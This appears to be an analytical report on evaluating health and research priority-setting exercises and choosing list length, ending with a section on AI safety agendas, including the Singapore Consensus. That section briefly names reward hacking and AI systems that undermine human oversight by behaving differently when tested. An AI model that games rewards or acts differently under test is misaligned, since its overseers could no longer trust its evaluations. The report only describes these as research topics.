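- The CF STORM trial tests whether patients can stop using some nebulisers once they start taking a modulator, a drug that acts on the faulty protein behind the disease. It addresses the first priority, simplifying treatment.
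- The GIFT-CF programme found differences in how food passes through the gut in people with the disease. It addresses the second priority, relieving stomach pain, bloating and nausea.

Much of the research was still under way, so the report is mostly evidence of money spent and studies in progress. It doesn't give the Trust's spending on other topics, so readers can't tell how far the priorities shaped its budget. *A refresh of the top 10 research priorities in cystic fibrosis* (Rowbotham, Smith and colleagues, 2023) cites at least £23 million of British funding, but this figure appears to count the same money, so it is probably not an independent check.

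Rowbotham and colleagues describe how the partnership chose a new top ten in 2022, keeping four of the original priorities. Researchers had not necessarily answered the other six. The organisers carried forward the 15 most popular questions from the old top 20, and these competed with 56 new ones at a time when modulators had changed many patients' lives.

A charity that reports on its own spending can choose its best examples. To avoid this, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, tried to find every British grant for childhood cancer research, whether or not it fitted the JLA list. They identified 66 likely funders, of which 30 provided data, 19 had funded nothing relevant, and 17 declined or didn't reply. One researcher matched the grants to the 23 questions that had reached the final workshop, and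 a second checked a random fifth of them, agreeing on 88%.

The search found 452 studies worth nearly £113 million, with awards from January 2020 to July 2025. Every study matched at least one of the 23 questions, but this is weak evidence of alignment because the first priority, "effective and kinder" treatments, covers almost any research on treating cancer. That priority accounted for 365 of the studies, and 85% of those were pre-clinical, meaning laboratory work that comes before tests on patients. The search found no study on the priority children had ranked first, which was making hospital a better experience, with better food, toys and internet access.

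Five of the 23 questions had no funding. Researchers had completed 253 of the studies, but Bish and colleagues did not check whether any of them had answered one of the questions.

### Measuring effort is not measuring answers

In 2018, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues revisited the 100 questions that the Cambridge workshop had drawn up a decade earlier. Their paper, *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, examined which questions still mattered and which ones researchers had worked on.

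To measure relevance, Jucker and colleagues surveyed 222 people, mostly conservation scientists and practitioners. Each person rated ten randomly chosen questions from 1 to 10 for relevance and for their own familiarity with the topic, which gave about 22 ratings per question. To measure effort, they searched a database of academic papers for reviews published since the start of 2009. The searches returned 23,611 reviews. Where a search found more than 100, they assessed only a sample. They assessed 6,934 reviews in total from their titles and abstracts, judged 2,142 pertinent, and estimated an average of 53 pertinent reviews per question.

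The correlation between relevance and effort was 0.29, so relevance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in effort (0.29 squared). Jucker and colleagues identified 21 questions as relevant but neglected, many of them about freshwater ecosystems, how societies affect nature, and whether conservation projects work.

A question counted as neglected if it was in the upper half for relevance and the lower half for effort. About 25 of the 100 questions would qualify by chance if relevance and effort were unrelated, and about 20 would be expected to qualify with a correlation of 0.29, so finding 21 is unsurprising. The names of the neglected questions are more useful than the total, because funders can see from them which relevant questions receive little effort.

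The relevance scores are biased because people gave higher scores to topics they knew. Questions about new technology, including nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms, scored lowest for both relevance and familiarity. Weighting each answer by the respondent's familiarity barely changed the results. This weighting can't correct the bias, because it gives more influence to people who work on a topic and may overrate it.

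This also makes the correlation hard to interpret. Researchers may have worked on certain questions because they were important, or people may have come to think a question important because they had read so much about it. Jucker and colleagues raise both possibilities and can't decide between them. Ratings from before the research took place would have helped.

Counting reviews is a reasonable way to measure how much work researchers have done on a question. In a preliminary analysis, Jucker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the number of reviews and the number of original articles. But neither count measures whether researchers have answered the question. Sixty reviews of one question might all conclude that the evidence is poor, while a single large, well-designed study might settle another and leave little more to write about. Broad questions also attract more papers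 than narrow ones.

After five or ten years, evaluators could repeat the literature check that JLA partnerships carry out at the start, to see how many priorities a systematic review had since answered. This wouldn't work for very broad questions, but a completion rate for those would mean little anyway.

Even organisers who control the next stage can wait a long time for answers. In 2015 and 2016, the Consumers and Communication Group of Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, ran a priority-setting exercise in Australia. It surveyed 151 people online, held a workshop of 28, and chose five reviews to carry out. Synnot, Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group’s systematic review priority-setting project*, report that one of the five became two separate reviews, making six. More than three years after the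 exercise, all six had a published protocol (a plan of the methods), but none of the reviews had been published.

Conditions were unusually favourable because the list was short and the group that chose the topics also gave the review teams extra editorial help and obtained funding for two of the reviews. Synnot and colleagues attribute the delay to the size and complexity of the reviews and to teams working on them largely in unfunded time. For comparison, Cochrane expected its urgent reviews on COVID-19 to take between six weeks and six months. Synnot and colleagues also report that the exercise led the group to involve patients more in its other work, which is plausible, though they were evaluating their own project.

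### National and global lists

Zambia had held up to six priority-setting exercises for health research without evaluating any of them. *Evaluating health research priority-setting in low-income countries* (Kapiriri, Schuster-Wallace and Chanda-Kapata, 2018) draws on 28 interviews from 2015 and 2016, mostly with government officials and university staff. The interviewees described strong political support for research but little money to carry out the priorities or monitor them. Funders largely decided what researchers studied. Ministries, universities and charities each had their own plans, and one interviewee warned that other institutions would not carry out the ministry's priorities unless they had helped to set them.

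The interviews give reasons why the priorities might have failed, but they don't show what share were completed. The framework that Kapiriri and colleagues used recommends checking budget documents to see whether money followed the priorities, which would have provided stronger evidence than interviews. Such a check would now be a large job, because a further exercise in 2018, after the interviews, produced 294 priorities, including 66 on malaria and one on diabetes.

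During the COVID-19 pandemic, research funders showed that monitoring can start almost immediately after priorities are set. The WHO published a roadmap of research priorities in March 2020. On 3 April, two groups that coordinate funders launched a public database of COVID-19 research projects, classified by those priorities. The groups asked funders to fill in a standard spreadsheet and searched online grant databases for the rest. By October 2022, the database held 20,006 projects from 351 funders, worth at least $7.4 billion, according to *A living mapping review for COVID-19 funded research projects* (Bucher, Antonio and colleagues, 2023).

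The database recorded only the first step, funding, but it did so as soon as funders announced their grants, long before any results. A gap could therefore be noticed while there was still time to fill it. For example, *Funding and COVID-19 research in Africa* reports that in July 2020 only 4.5% of 1,858 projects (about 84) involved an African country. By contrast, Bish and colleagues had to ask funders for records going back more than five years.

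Smaller exercises can copy part of this with little effort. Some of the charities that Staley and colleagues spoke to had added a box to their grant application forms for researchers to tick if their project addressed a priority. A ticked box is only the applicant's claim, though, so someone still needs to compare the proposal with the original question.

Even complete records can't show what effect the roadmap had, because governments and companies would have paid for research on vaccines and treatments in 2020 without it.

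### What would have happened without the list

No follow-up study so far has compared the chosen priorities with similar questions that weren't on any list. Tatum coded only top ten priorities, so we can't tell whether its 17% funding rate is impressive or disappointing. If similar unlisted questions get funding 5% of the time, the lists may have made a large difference, but if the rate is also 17%, they probably made none.

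For the same reason, a high completion rate isn't necessarily a good sign. Organisers could reach 100% by choosing ten topics that funders already support. Participants in the cystic fibrosis partnership's 2017 workshop, by contrast, left out modulators, one of the most active areas of drug research, because they thought this work would progress whether or not it was a priority. This choice probably lowered the list's completion rate and made the list more useful.

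A before-and-after comparison would help, provided it also includes some topics outside the list. If the share of cystic fibrosis trials on the ten priorities rose after 2017, the list might be responsible, but so might a new drug that raised questions about how to simplify treatment.

A stronger design compares questions just above the cut-off with questions just below it. A workshop's tenth and eleventh questions are usually about equally important to the participants, but only the tenth appears in the top ten. If those just above get funding much more often, the list is a likely reason:

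effect at the cut-off = share funded just above − share funded just below

Bish and colleagues published enough detail to try this for children's cancer, assuming their question numbers follow the workshop's ranking. A study that addressed several questions counts once for each, so the funding across questions adds up to more than the £113 million total.

| Position on the list | Questions with no funding | Matching studies | Matching funding |
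|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 of 5 | 505 | £123.7 million |
| 6 to 10 | 1 of 5 | 32 | £5.0 million |
| 11 to 15 | 1 of 5 | 34 | £8.1 million |
| 16 to 23 | 3 of 8 | 15 | £3.2 million |

The top ten's large lead over the other questions comes mostly from the broad first priority, so it is weak evidence of the list's influence. Near the cut-off, the five questions that missed the top ten attracted slightly more studies and more money than the five that only just made it. This comparison does not show that the list failed, because it covers only ten questions and some of the grants date from before the partnership had finished its work.

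A convincing test would have to combine many partnerships. Suppose that 17% of the questions just above the cut-off get funding and 10% of those just below do. A study would need about 370 questions on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, if the questions are independent. If each partnership contributed three questions from each side, the study would need about 125 partnerships. More than 100 had used the JLA method by 2020, so a study of this size should be possible. Detecting a difference between 17% and 12% would take about 260 partnerships.

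The people who search for funded studies should not know whether a question made the cut-off, or they may look harder for the official priorities. The comparison also requires a full ranking. The JLA tells partnerships to publish the shortlist as well as the top ten, which makes the comparison possible. But publication also gives the lower questions some publicity, so the comparison may underestimate the effect of making the top ten. Exercises that use scores, such as those following the CHNRI method, suit this design well because they record how close each question came to being retained.

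Other problems could make the effect look too large. Suppose 15% of the questions on each side of the cutoff would have been funded without a list. If funders then move money from questions below the cutoff to those above it, the rates might become 20% above and 10% below. The difference is ten percentage points, although the retained priorities gained only five and the total number of funded questions hasn't changed. Participants may also think about funding when they settle the last few places, as they did with modulators, which would make the questions on either side less comparable.

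Even a good comparison at the cut-off would measure only the value of being in the top ten, not the value of the follow-up work that Staley and colleagues' interviewees thought so important. To test that work, several partnerships could each pick five of their ten priorities at random and hold workshops on them with researchers and funders straight away, then hold workshops on the other five two years later, so that no priority is left out. If the priorities with early workshops attracted clearly more funding in those two years, the workshops would be the most likely reason.

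## Deciding how many priorities to retain

Organisers tend to set the length of a priority list by following a convention, looking for a drop in the scores, working out how many questions they have the resources to pursue, or settling on a number that the participants or steering group will accept. Only the third method takes account of how much research is likely to follow.

### How organisers arrive at a number

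The convention is to retain ten priorities. The James Lind Alliance treated a "top 10" as the standard result in its 2013 guidebook and kept that number in the 2021 edition. Crocker, Ogden and Moore (2023), in *Priorities for Health and Care Research*, examined 63 partnerships that finished between 2016 and 2020, and only four produced something other than one list of ten priorities. The scoliosis partnership retained 12 priorities, a partnership on a rare liver disease retained 11, and one on rare musculoskeletal diseases had two priorities tied for tenth place. A partnership on early osteoarthritis of the hip and knee published three top tens, each for a different type of priority.

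An explicit argument for retaining ten priorities, rather than eight or 15, is hard to find. The James Lind Alliance likes survey respondents to choose and rank ten questions partly because it prepares them to choose a top ten at the workshop, but this reason presupposes a top ten. Ten is probably popular because the questions fit on one page and a group can agree on them in a day, though both would also be true of eight or 12.

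In both editions of the JLA guidebook, the best long-term outcome for a partnership is that research on "one or more" of its questions goes ahead and changes patients' lives. A partnership could meet this standard even if researchers studied only one of its ten questions, so the JLA doesn't seem to have chosen ten as an estimate of how many questions researchers could take on.

Some organisers look for a natural break in the scores. *Scottish priorities for dementia and brain health research* (Lunter, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that reduced 142 candidate questions to 20 in two rounds of voting. The steering board had decided to keep about 50 questions after the first round, and the scores happened to drop at that point. In the second round, the scores dropped after positions 11, 14, 18 and 20, so the organisers could have justified stopping at any of these points. They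 had already set a maximum of 20 and kept all 20. Half of these concerned dementia and half keeping the brain healthy, so the organisers published two top tens.

Breaks like these may arise by chance. If 20 scores were scattered at random, the widest gap between neighbours would be about 3.5 times the average gap. An organiser who looks for a break will nearly always find one, and might choose the one that keeps a favourite question on the list. Fixing a maximum beforehand, as the Scottish board did, limits this freedom, just as announcing a Delphi threshold in advance does.

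Budgets determine the length of the list less often. In *Identifying priority interventions for stroke in Ireland through stakeholder engagement*, a protocol based on the JLA method, the organisers plan to retain five priorities. They explain that their topic is narrower than usual and that they have to carry out an economic evaluation of every priority. The second reason is better than convention, because they know what each extra priority will cost.

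In *Potential research priorities for understanding and treating severe paranoia (persecutory delusions)*, Sher, Kabir and colleagues (2024) asked 157 people to choose ten questions each from a list of 38. The steering group then met to discuss the cut-off and settled on 15, because the first 15 covered a wide range of issues and many of them were popular with all the stakeholder groups. The organisers had hoped from the start not to restrict research unnecessarily, which is a reasonable aim but doesn't justify stopping at 15.

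### Completion rates and the number of answers

Organisers can raise a list's completion rate by publishing fewer questions, but a funder usually cares more about how many answers the money buys. In a simple model, one of these figures can rise while the other falls.

Suppose a funder can pay for 40 researcher-years, which is eight researchers for five years, and divides them evenly among N questions. Each question then gets x = 40/N years of work. Suppose also that each year of work on an unanswered question has the same chance of producing the answer, however many years came before it. The probability that researchers answer a question is

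probability of an answer = 1 − exp(−x/8)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the 8 sets the difficulty: eight years of work give a 63% chance of an answer.

In many fields, though, the first years yield little because researchers have to hire staff, get ethical approval and collect data. A formula with this slow start is

probability of an answer = x² / (x² + 64)

One year of work now gives a chance of less than 2%, compared with 12% under the first formula. Eight years give 50%.

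| Questions on the list | Researcher-years per question | Steady progress: share answered | Steady progress: expected answers | Slow start: share answered | Slow start: expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 63% | 3.2 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 39% | 3.9 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 22% | 4.4 | 6% | 1.2 |

With steady progress, the list of 20 produces the most answers even though it has the lowest completion rate. The eighth year on a question is less useful than the first because researchers may already have found the answer, so the funder gains by moving that year to a new question. The gain is limited because even an endless list would produce only five answers (40/8).

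With a slow start, the longer lists do worse on both measures. A list can also be too short, since the funder could expect only 1.7 answers if it put all 40 years into two questions. Five questions is best here because the chance of an answer per year of work is highest when each question gets eight years.

The numbers are invented, but funders can often tell which formula better fits their field. Clinical trials resemble the slow start, because a trial that recruits a quarter of the patients it needs usually can't answer its question. Collecting reports of a rare side effect is more like steady progress, because each report adds some information.

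A longer list reduces the number of answers only if the funder spreads the work over all of it. A funder could publish 20 questions but spend eight years on each of only five of them. With a slow start, it would still expect 2.5 answers, but its completion rate would be only 13%, so anyone judging it by that rate would think it had done much worse than with a list of five.

The model also treats all questions as equally valuable, which favours long lists. With steady progress, a list of ten produces 3.9 answers, all to the top ten questions. A list of 20 produces 2.2 answers to those questions and 2.2 to the next ten. The funder gives up 1.7 answers to higher-ranked questions to gain 2.2 to lower-ranked ones, so the longer list is better only if the lower-ranked questions are worth nearly 80% as much as the higher-ranked ones.

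### What real lists can tell us

The published follow-ups cover lists of very different lengths.

| Exercise | Priorities or questions | What the checker counted | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane review topics in Australia (Synnot and colleagues) | 5 | Review published after three years | 0% | 0 |
| JLA top tens (Tatum) | 10 | Funded research under way or completed | 17% | 1.7 per list |
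| JLA childhood cancer shortlist (Bish and colleagues) | 23 | At least one matching funded study | 78% | 18 |
| Philippine agenda, 2011–2016 (Otayza and colleagues) | 56 | Funds received | 80% | 45 |
| Philippine agenda, 2006–2010 (Otayza and colleagues) | 422 | Funds received | 23% | 96 |

Longer lists contain more priorities with funding or research, but this would probably happen even if no funder had read any of the lists, because checking 422 topics for research gives more chances to find some than checking ten. The share of priorities with funding or research shows no clear pattern with list length.

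The table can't show how long a list should be, because the exercises differ in field, budget, period and the step they measured. The Cochrane group, for example, would score 100% if the table counted published protocols. The two Philippine editions share a country and a measure, but the agencies that controlled the money had chosen the shorter list themselves. JLA partnerships are the largest set of similar exercises, but nearly all of them have a top ten, so list length hardly varies among them.

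The wider literature doesn't help much. Only one of the 31 reviews that Tan and colleagues examined had enough detail on implementation to report what the priority-setting exercises it covered had achieved. None had evidence that healthcare practice had changed.

The JLA could test the effect of list length by asking some partnerships, chosen at random, to publish a top five and others a top 15. Workshops already rank the whole shortlist, so this would add almost no work. Five years later, someone could count the studies on every question that reached the workshops, including those left off the published list.

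### How uncertain the cut-off is

Wherever organisers put the cut-off, the questions on either side of it are likely to be close. Suppose 25 people rate each question, and their ratings of any one question have a standard deviation of one point. Suppose also that a very large panel of similar people would rate the tenth question 0.1 points above the 11th. The average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. If the errors for the two questions are independent and roughly normal, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2 × √2 = 0.28. The chance that the panel puts the questions in the right order is then

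Φ(0.1 / 0.28) = 0.64

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the ratio into a probability. The panel's ratings are right only a little more often than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time.

If the same people rate both questions, generous raters raise both averages, so some of the error cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two ratings, the chance of ranking the questions in the right order rises to 69%. Recruiting more people improves this chance slowly. With independent errors, 100 raters would get the order right 76% of the time, and the organisers would need about 540 to reach 95%.

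The paranoia survey had gaps of this kind. The second-placed question had 59 votes and the ninth had 50. If a different 157 similar people had voted, each total would typically have moved by about six votes, so even these two questions could easily have changed places. Sher and colleagues also published a top 15 for each of several stakeholder groups, but ties for 15th place extended the researchers' list to 19 questions.

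Ranking two neighbouring questions in the wrong order usually does little harm. If the 11th question replaces the 10th, the list loses a question that people rated 0.1 points higher. Organisers shouldn't spend hours arguing over such a pair or tell supporters of the excluded question that the vote proved it less important. They could treat questions with similar scores as tied and break the tie by a rule they announced beforehand, such as preferring a subject that the list doesn't yet cover.

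Errors that most raters share are more serious, and moving the cut-off from 10 to 12 won't correct them. If nobody on a panel has worked in a rural clinic, the panel may rank a question about rural clinics 30th when it belongs in the top five.

### The case for a short list

Supporters of short lists say that such lists focus effort. This matters most where research starts slowly, because spreading money thinly could leave every question unanswered. But a list can focus effort only if funders follow it. A funder that chooses five questions and pays for nothing else has focused its own spending, whereas a partnership with no research budget depends on outside funders doing the same. The researchers whom Staley and colleagues interviewed mostly used JLA priorities to support studies they already had in mind.

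A short list also makes it easier to hold people to account. One person can track ten questions, call the likely funders and report on each question every year, but doing the same for 422 would be a full-time job. Every priority on the first Philippine agenda had an agency or group of agencies in charge of it, but most received no money. The length of the list therefore probably matters less than whether whoever is responsible can pay for research or persuade somebody else to.

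The third advantage of a short list is that people can remember it, or at least read it to the end. Ten questions fit on a slide or in a newspaper article, and the JLA reports that *The Sun*, a British tabloid, covered the launch of the top ten for endometriosis. A tabloid seems less likely to cover 80 questions. Memorability matters mainly for publicity, though, because researchers writing grant applications can look the list up. Organisers can get the same publicity by promoting a few questions and putting the rest on a website.

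### The case for a long list

Retaining more questions makes it less likely that errors in the ranking will exclude a good one. Suppose the true ratings fall by 0.1 points from one rank to the next, and 25 people rate each question as before. If the organisers retain every question rated above a fixed cutoff halfway between the true ratings of the tenth and 11th questions, the tenth question has about a 60% chance of being retained. If they lower the cutoff by 0.5 points, which adds about five questions, its chance rises above 99%.

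The drawback of this protection is that the five extra questions compete with the top ten for money. Organisers can avoid most of that competition by publishing the extra questions as a reserve list. The funder can then still see a question that should have ranked tenth but came 13th by chance, without having to split its budget 15 ways.

A long list can also suit more funders. According to recommendations on the James Lind Alliance website, the NIHR, the public funder most often expected to respond, may not be the best one for many of the questions that partnerships now produce. Charities, for example, usually fund research on one disease or one kind of care. If each question independently had a 10% chance of suiting a particular charity, the charity would find at least one suitable question on 41% of lists of five, 65% of lists of ten and 88% of lists of 20.

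In this case, the model with 40 researcher-years is misleading because a longer list may attract money that the organisers didn't have. The argument is much weaker for a funder setting priorities for its own budget.

Small groups may also do better with a long list. *Identifying research priorities for pituitary adenoma surgery* describes an international exercise to set priorities for surgery on a usually benign tumour at the base of the brain. In a survey, 155 people each chose ten of 33 questions. The top ten for patients, caregivers and charities shared three questions with the top ten for health professionals, the number expected by chance (10 × 10/33 = 3.0). The two lists contained 17 different questions, so a single top ten would leave out at least seven of them. The organisers took 21 questions to the final workshop to keep a balance.

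A slightly longer list often won't help the smallest groups. In the Scottish exercise, four of the top ten questions among people aged 18 to 39 ranked outside the overall top 50, so even a list of 40 would have left them out. Only 24 people were in that age group, which makes its top ten unreliable but also explains why it had so little influence on the overall result. Reserving a place for each group's favourite question would protect small groups better than adding ten places open to everyone.

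Organisers can also have someone check the rejected questions. A JLA partnership on dementia removed questions that only one or two people had submitted, then had a charity's helpline team look through them and try to rescue those that mattered to marginalised people, who were less likely to have filled in the survey.

### How broad questions get around the limit

Any steering group can shorten a list without dropping any topics by making the questions broader. Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, show how far this could go, though that wasn't their aim. They grouped 515 priorities from 51 British JLA partnerships into 89 themes and subthemes under seven headings, including "quality of life", "causes and prevention" and "treatment and management".

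Each theme had to include priorities from at least three partnerships and generally had to cover more than one area of health, so funders can use the themes to find research that would help several groups of patients at once. For example, the theme of supporting people in work drew on the lists for autism, depression and early osteoarthritis. Crocker and colleagues also built an interactive tool that links the themes to the original priorities.

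If a government published the seven headings as its national priorities for health research, the list would be shorter than any top ten, but nearly every medical study would match at least one heading. The government could therefore report a 100% completion rate within a year without changing any grants.

Many of the original priorities were already broad. For their 2023 report, Crocker and colleagues had two people independently classify each priority by the type of research it needed, such as finding causes or evaluating treatments. The reviewers often disagreed, and still did so fairly often after practising. If two experienced people can't agree on what kind of research a priority needs, a funder will struggle to tell when that research is complete.

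Priority questions are broad partly because each can merge many submissions. *Research priorities in children requiring elective surgery* combined 801 submissions into 75 questions, so ten average questions from that list would represent about 107 submissions.

*Identifying top 10 primary care research priorities from international stakeholders* describes another exercise, in which the organisers searched for evidence on 20 randomly chosen questions to check whether research had already answered them. They found it "very challenging" to say whether any had an adequate answer, and gave up the detailed searches. If nobody can tell whether a question has been answered before the exercise, nobody will be able to tell ten years later either.

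The JLA defends some breadth, describing the top ten as a way to highlight important areas, not necessarily to produce specific research questions. Broad wording also lets researchers in different places adapt a priority to local conditions. *Protocol for a Global Burns Research Priority Setting Partnership* gives this as a reason for listing ten areas of burns care and writing the specific questions later, since a hospital in a rich country and a clinic far from any burns specialist may need different studies.

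This is a fair defence, but it means a top ten gives little indication of how much research people are asking for. After publishing its first top ten, the cystic fibrosis partnership examined four of the priorities more closely through surveys and focus groups, then asked patients and others in the cystic fibrosis community to rank eight specific questions for clinical trials, an average of two per priority. At that rate, all ten priorities would have produced 20 questions. Organisers should count the specific questions before comparing the list with the money available.

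### Setting the length step by step

The procedure below suits an exercise whose organisers control a budget or can make a reasonable guess at what others will spend.

1. **Estimate capacity.** Add up the researcher-years that funders have promised for the life of the list, and count uncertain money at a discount. If a charity is 50% likely to pay for ten years of work, count five. Keep some capacity back for studies that take longer than planned. A funder with 40 researcher-years might plan to use 32.

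2. **Set a minimum effort for each question.** Ask researchers to describe the smallest study that could change a decision, and how many years of work it would take. If they can't describe one because the question is too broad, split it and estimate each part separately.

3. **Cut where the capacity runs out.** Start at the top of the ranking and add up the minimums. If the first six questions need 6, 3, 10, 4, 5 and 4 years, they use all 32, and the list should have six priorities. If the next question in line needs more than what is left, the organisers can look for a partner to share it or move on to one that fits, but they should choose the rule before they see which questions it favours.

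4. **Keep a reserve list.** Publish the questions below the cut-off in order. In a JLA partnership there are typically another 10 to 15, according to Staley and Crowe (2019), in *More than a Top 10*. A reserve question should move up when researchers have answered a retained priority, or when new money arrives. It shouldn't automatically replace a priority that nobody has funded, because the list would gradually fill up with topics that funders already like.

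5. **Name an owner for each priority.** The owner approaches funders, keeps in touch with the people who proposed the question and reports on progress. Staley and Crowe advise partnerships to decide at the beginning who will be accountable for what happens after publication and how to pay for the follow-up work. The owner also needs something to offer. COHRED, the Council on Health Research for Development, recommends a dedicated line in the government's budget and calls for proposals on the priority areas.

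6. **Fix a review date.** Lunter and colleagues expect a review and a new cycle in Scotland in five to ten years, if they can find the money. Two dates would be better than one. After about two years, the owners can check which priorities have funding, while there is still time to approach other funders. The full review should wait until the first studies are due to finish, unless a new treatment or a new health problem makes the list out of date sooner. COHRED also recommends an open way for people to challenge the agenda, so that somebody with new evidence doesn't have to wait for the next review.

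Many organisers have no research money, so their limit is the time they can spend promoting the list. If each priority takes a coordinator about 15 days of meetings and drafting, a charity that can spare 90 days can properly support six. It can still publish the other questions for any funder who wants them, as long as readers can see which six somebody is working on.

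## How priorities for AI safety research have been chosen so far

AI safety researchers look for ways to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or behaviour that people can't control. Small teams of researchers wrote the field's early agendas. More recently, organisers have consulted larger groups through two international meetings and a survey of experts.

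### Agendas written by researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described five research problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking (when a system finds a loophole in how people score its work), supervising systems with little human feedback, letting systems explore safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training. Eight years later, Anwar and colleagues published an agenda of 18 broad challenges and more than 200 research questions for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

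The two lists differ in length mainly because they had different purposes. Amodei and colleagues wanted to show that researchers could already do practical work on AI accidents, and five examples were enough. Anwar and colleagues were surveying a field that had grown much larger.

Each agenda's authors decided alone what to include, without a priority-setting exercise. A small team can work quickly, keep its questions consistent and include an idea that most of the field would vote down. But a funder who can pay for ten projects can't tell from 200 unranked questions where to begin, or how many other researchers would have chosen the same ones.

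### The Singapore Consensus

The best-known attempt to agree on an agenda across companies, academics and governments began at a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) set out three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. A second meeting in May 2026 led to an updated edition in July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It added a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers how society can prepare for, notice and recover from AI incidents.

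| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Attendance | More than 100 people from 11 countries | More than 100 people from 13 countries |
| Names on the contributor list | About 110 | About 120 |
| Members of the planning or steering committee | 8 | 14 |
| Broad areas | 3 | 4 |
| Numbered topics | 13 | 13 |
| Vote, ranking or cut-off | None described | None described |

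Participants in Singapore commented on a draft, whereas in most health priority-setting exercises they propose candidate questions before anyone writes a list. The draft of the first edition was based on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Yoshua Bengio chaired with the backing of 33 governments. It also drew on 13 other frameworks, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, and Anwar and colleagues. The planning committee sent the draft to everyone who was due to attend. Participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the writers aimed to keep the points that had broad consensus. The second edition updates the 2025 text and was also revised over several rounds of comments.

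Participants could suggest new topics, but the draft probably still had a strong influence on the list, because people find it easier to comment on what is in front of them than to notice what is missing. The choice of writers therefore matters. The 2026 section on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify, cites work by Casper and colleagues six times. This may only reflect who has studied the subject, but writers are likely to cover their own fields more fully than fields none of them work in.

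### Whether the contributors ranked anything

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI's web page about the first edition, describes identifying and prioritising research areas as a key goal of the meeting. Yet neither edition's account of the process mentions a vote, a ranking or a cut-off.

Neither account defines "broad consensus". A topic might have needed support from nearly everyone, or only a lack of strong objections. Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement among the contributors but acknowledge that not all of them agree on how to prioritise the research in the document. Readers can't check how many disagreed or about what.

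Without a cut-off, the length of the list depends on how one counts, and a funder could reasonably find four priorities or 40 in the 2026 edition. It has four areas and 13 numbered topics. Two of the topics are divided into numbered subtopics, and counting these separately gives 21. One topic, "Design and implementation", covers everything from cleaning training data to the safety of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. The text under the numbered headings covers more than 40 lines of research, most with a heading of their own.

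The second edition does narrow the list in two places. The summary picks out three priorities as critical after the events of the previous year:

- preventing misuse and preparing for it, particularly cyber attacks and sexual abuse images
- making open-weight models safer
- testing and controlling systems that may undermine human oversight, for example by behaving differently when they detect a test

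A note for policymakers then lists the research that "experts judge most urgent" for each of seven policy areas, such as child safety and biological security. The selection is broad, since the note refers to 16 of the 21 numbered topics and subtopics. The five it omits include those on truthfulness and on how models work internally. Casper and Mindermann don't explain how the experts judged urgency or how many did so.

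There are reasonable arguments for not ranking the topics. Both editions follow a model called defence in depth, in which several imperfect safeguards compensate for each other's weaknesses. The value of work on one topic therefore depends on what researchers achieve in others. For example, better filters on training data are more useful if monitoring after release is weak. Rival companies and governments may also find it easier to endorse an unranked list. Even so, a funder can't spend the same money on two topics and must still choose between them without guidance from the document.

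Agreement by discussion can also remove disputed topics without anyone noticing, as the JLA partnerships found. The Singapore Consensus seems to have kept at least some of them and added warnings. For example, it includes scalable oversight, in which less capable systems help people supervise more capable ones, with a warning that this may increase risk if developers use it to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. Keeping the topic with this caveat is more useful to a funder than leaving it out.

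### What wider participation can explain

Much of the fourth area, which looks like the biggest change between the two editions, was already in the 2025 edition. That edition listed societal resilience and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem as topics in the area of control. The 2026 edition moved both into the new area and added a topic on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. The total number of topics stayed at 13 partly because the section on risk assessment shrank from seven topics to five. For example, dangerous-capability testing became part of a broader topic on evaluation.

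The participants changed much more than the topics did. Only about 36 names appear on both contributor lists, so about 70% of the 2026 contributors were new, but 11 of the 13 topics in 2026 have an obvious counterpart in the first edition. The 2026 group started from the old text, so the topics may be similar because the writers kept most of it. The similarity would have been strong evidence of agreement if the group had reached its list independently.

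The number of countries rose from 11 to 13, but the contributor lists show more important changes in who took part:

- **Chinese companies.** People from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed in 2026. In 2025, the Chinese contributors had come mainly from universities and research institutes.
- **American companies and their laboratories.** Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had ten people between them in 2025 and six in 2026.
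- **The steering committee.** New members in 2026 included the heads of research bodies in Shanghai and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that leading developers set up.
- **The American government.** Neither list includes anyone with a federal affiliation, although many of the leading developers are American.

The fourth area may have been added for reasons other than wider participation. Casper and Mindermann attribute it to growing numbers of incidents, which had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The original participants might well have made the same change after the same year's events. Company participation more plausibly influenced the companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, because leading developers supplied information about their own practices. However, that report sets out ten principles for safe use and is not mainly a list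 of research priorities.

Wider participation may have improved the document in ways that don't appear in its contents list, such as correcting an error or changing a definition. The organisers could check by publishing the first draft beside the final text, with the comment that led to each major change. They could also ask half of the participants to list their priorities before seeing the draft. If those people named topics that the others never mentioned, the draft probably narrowed the discussion.

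Some groups had little or no input into either edition. Casper and Mindermann point out that contributors from only some parts of the world drafted the document in English, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI. Neither edition describes any consultation with ordinary users, the nearest equivalent to patients in a health priority-setting exercise. This seems a particular gap for one of the seven policy areas, mental health and consumer protection, where the harm falls directly on users.

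### A survey that ranks research areas

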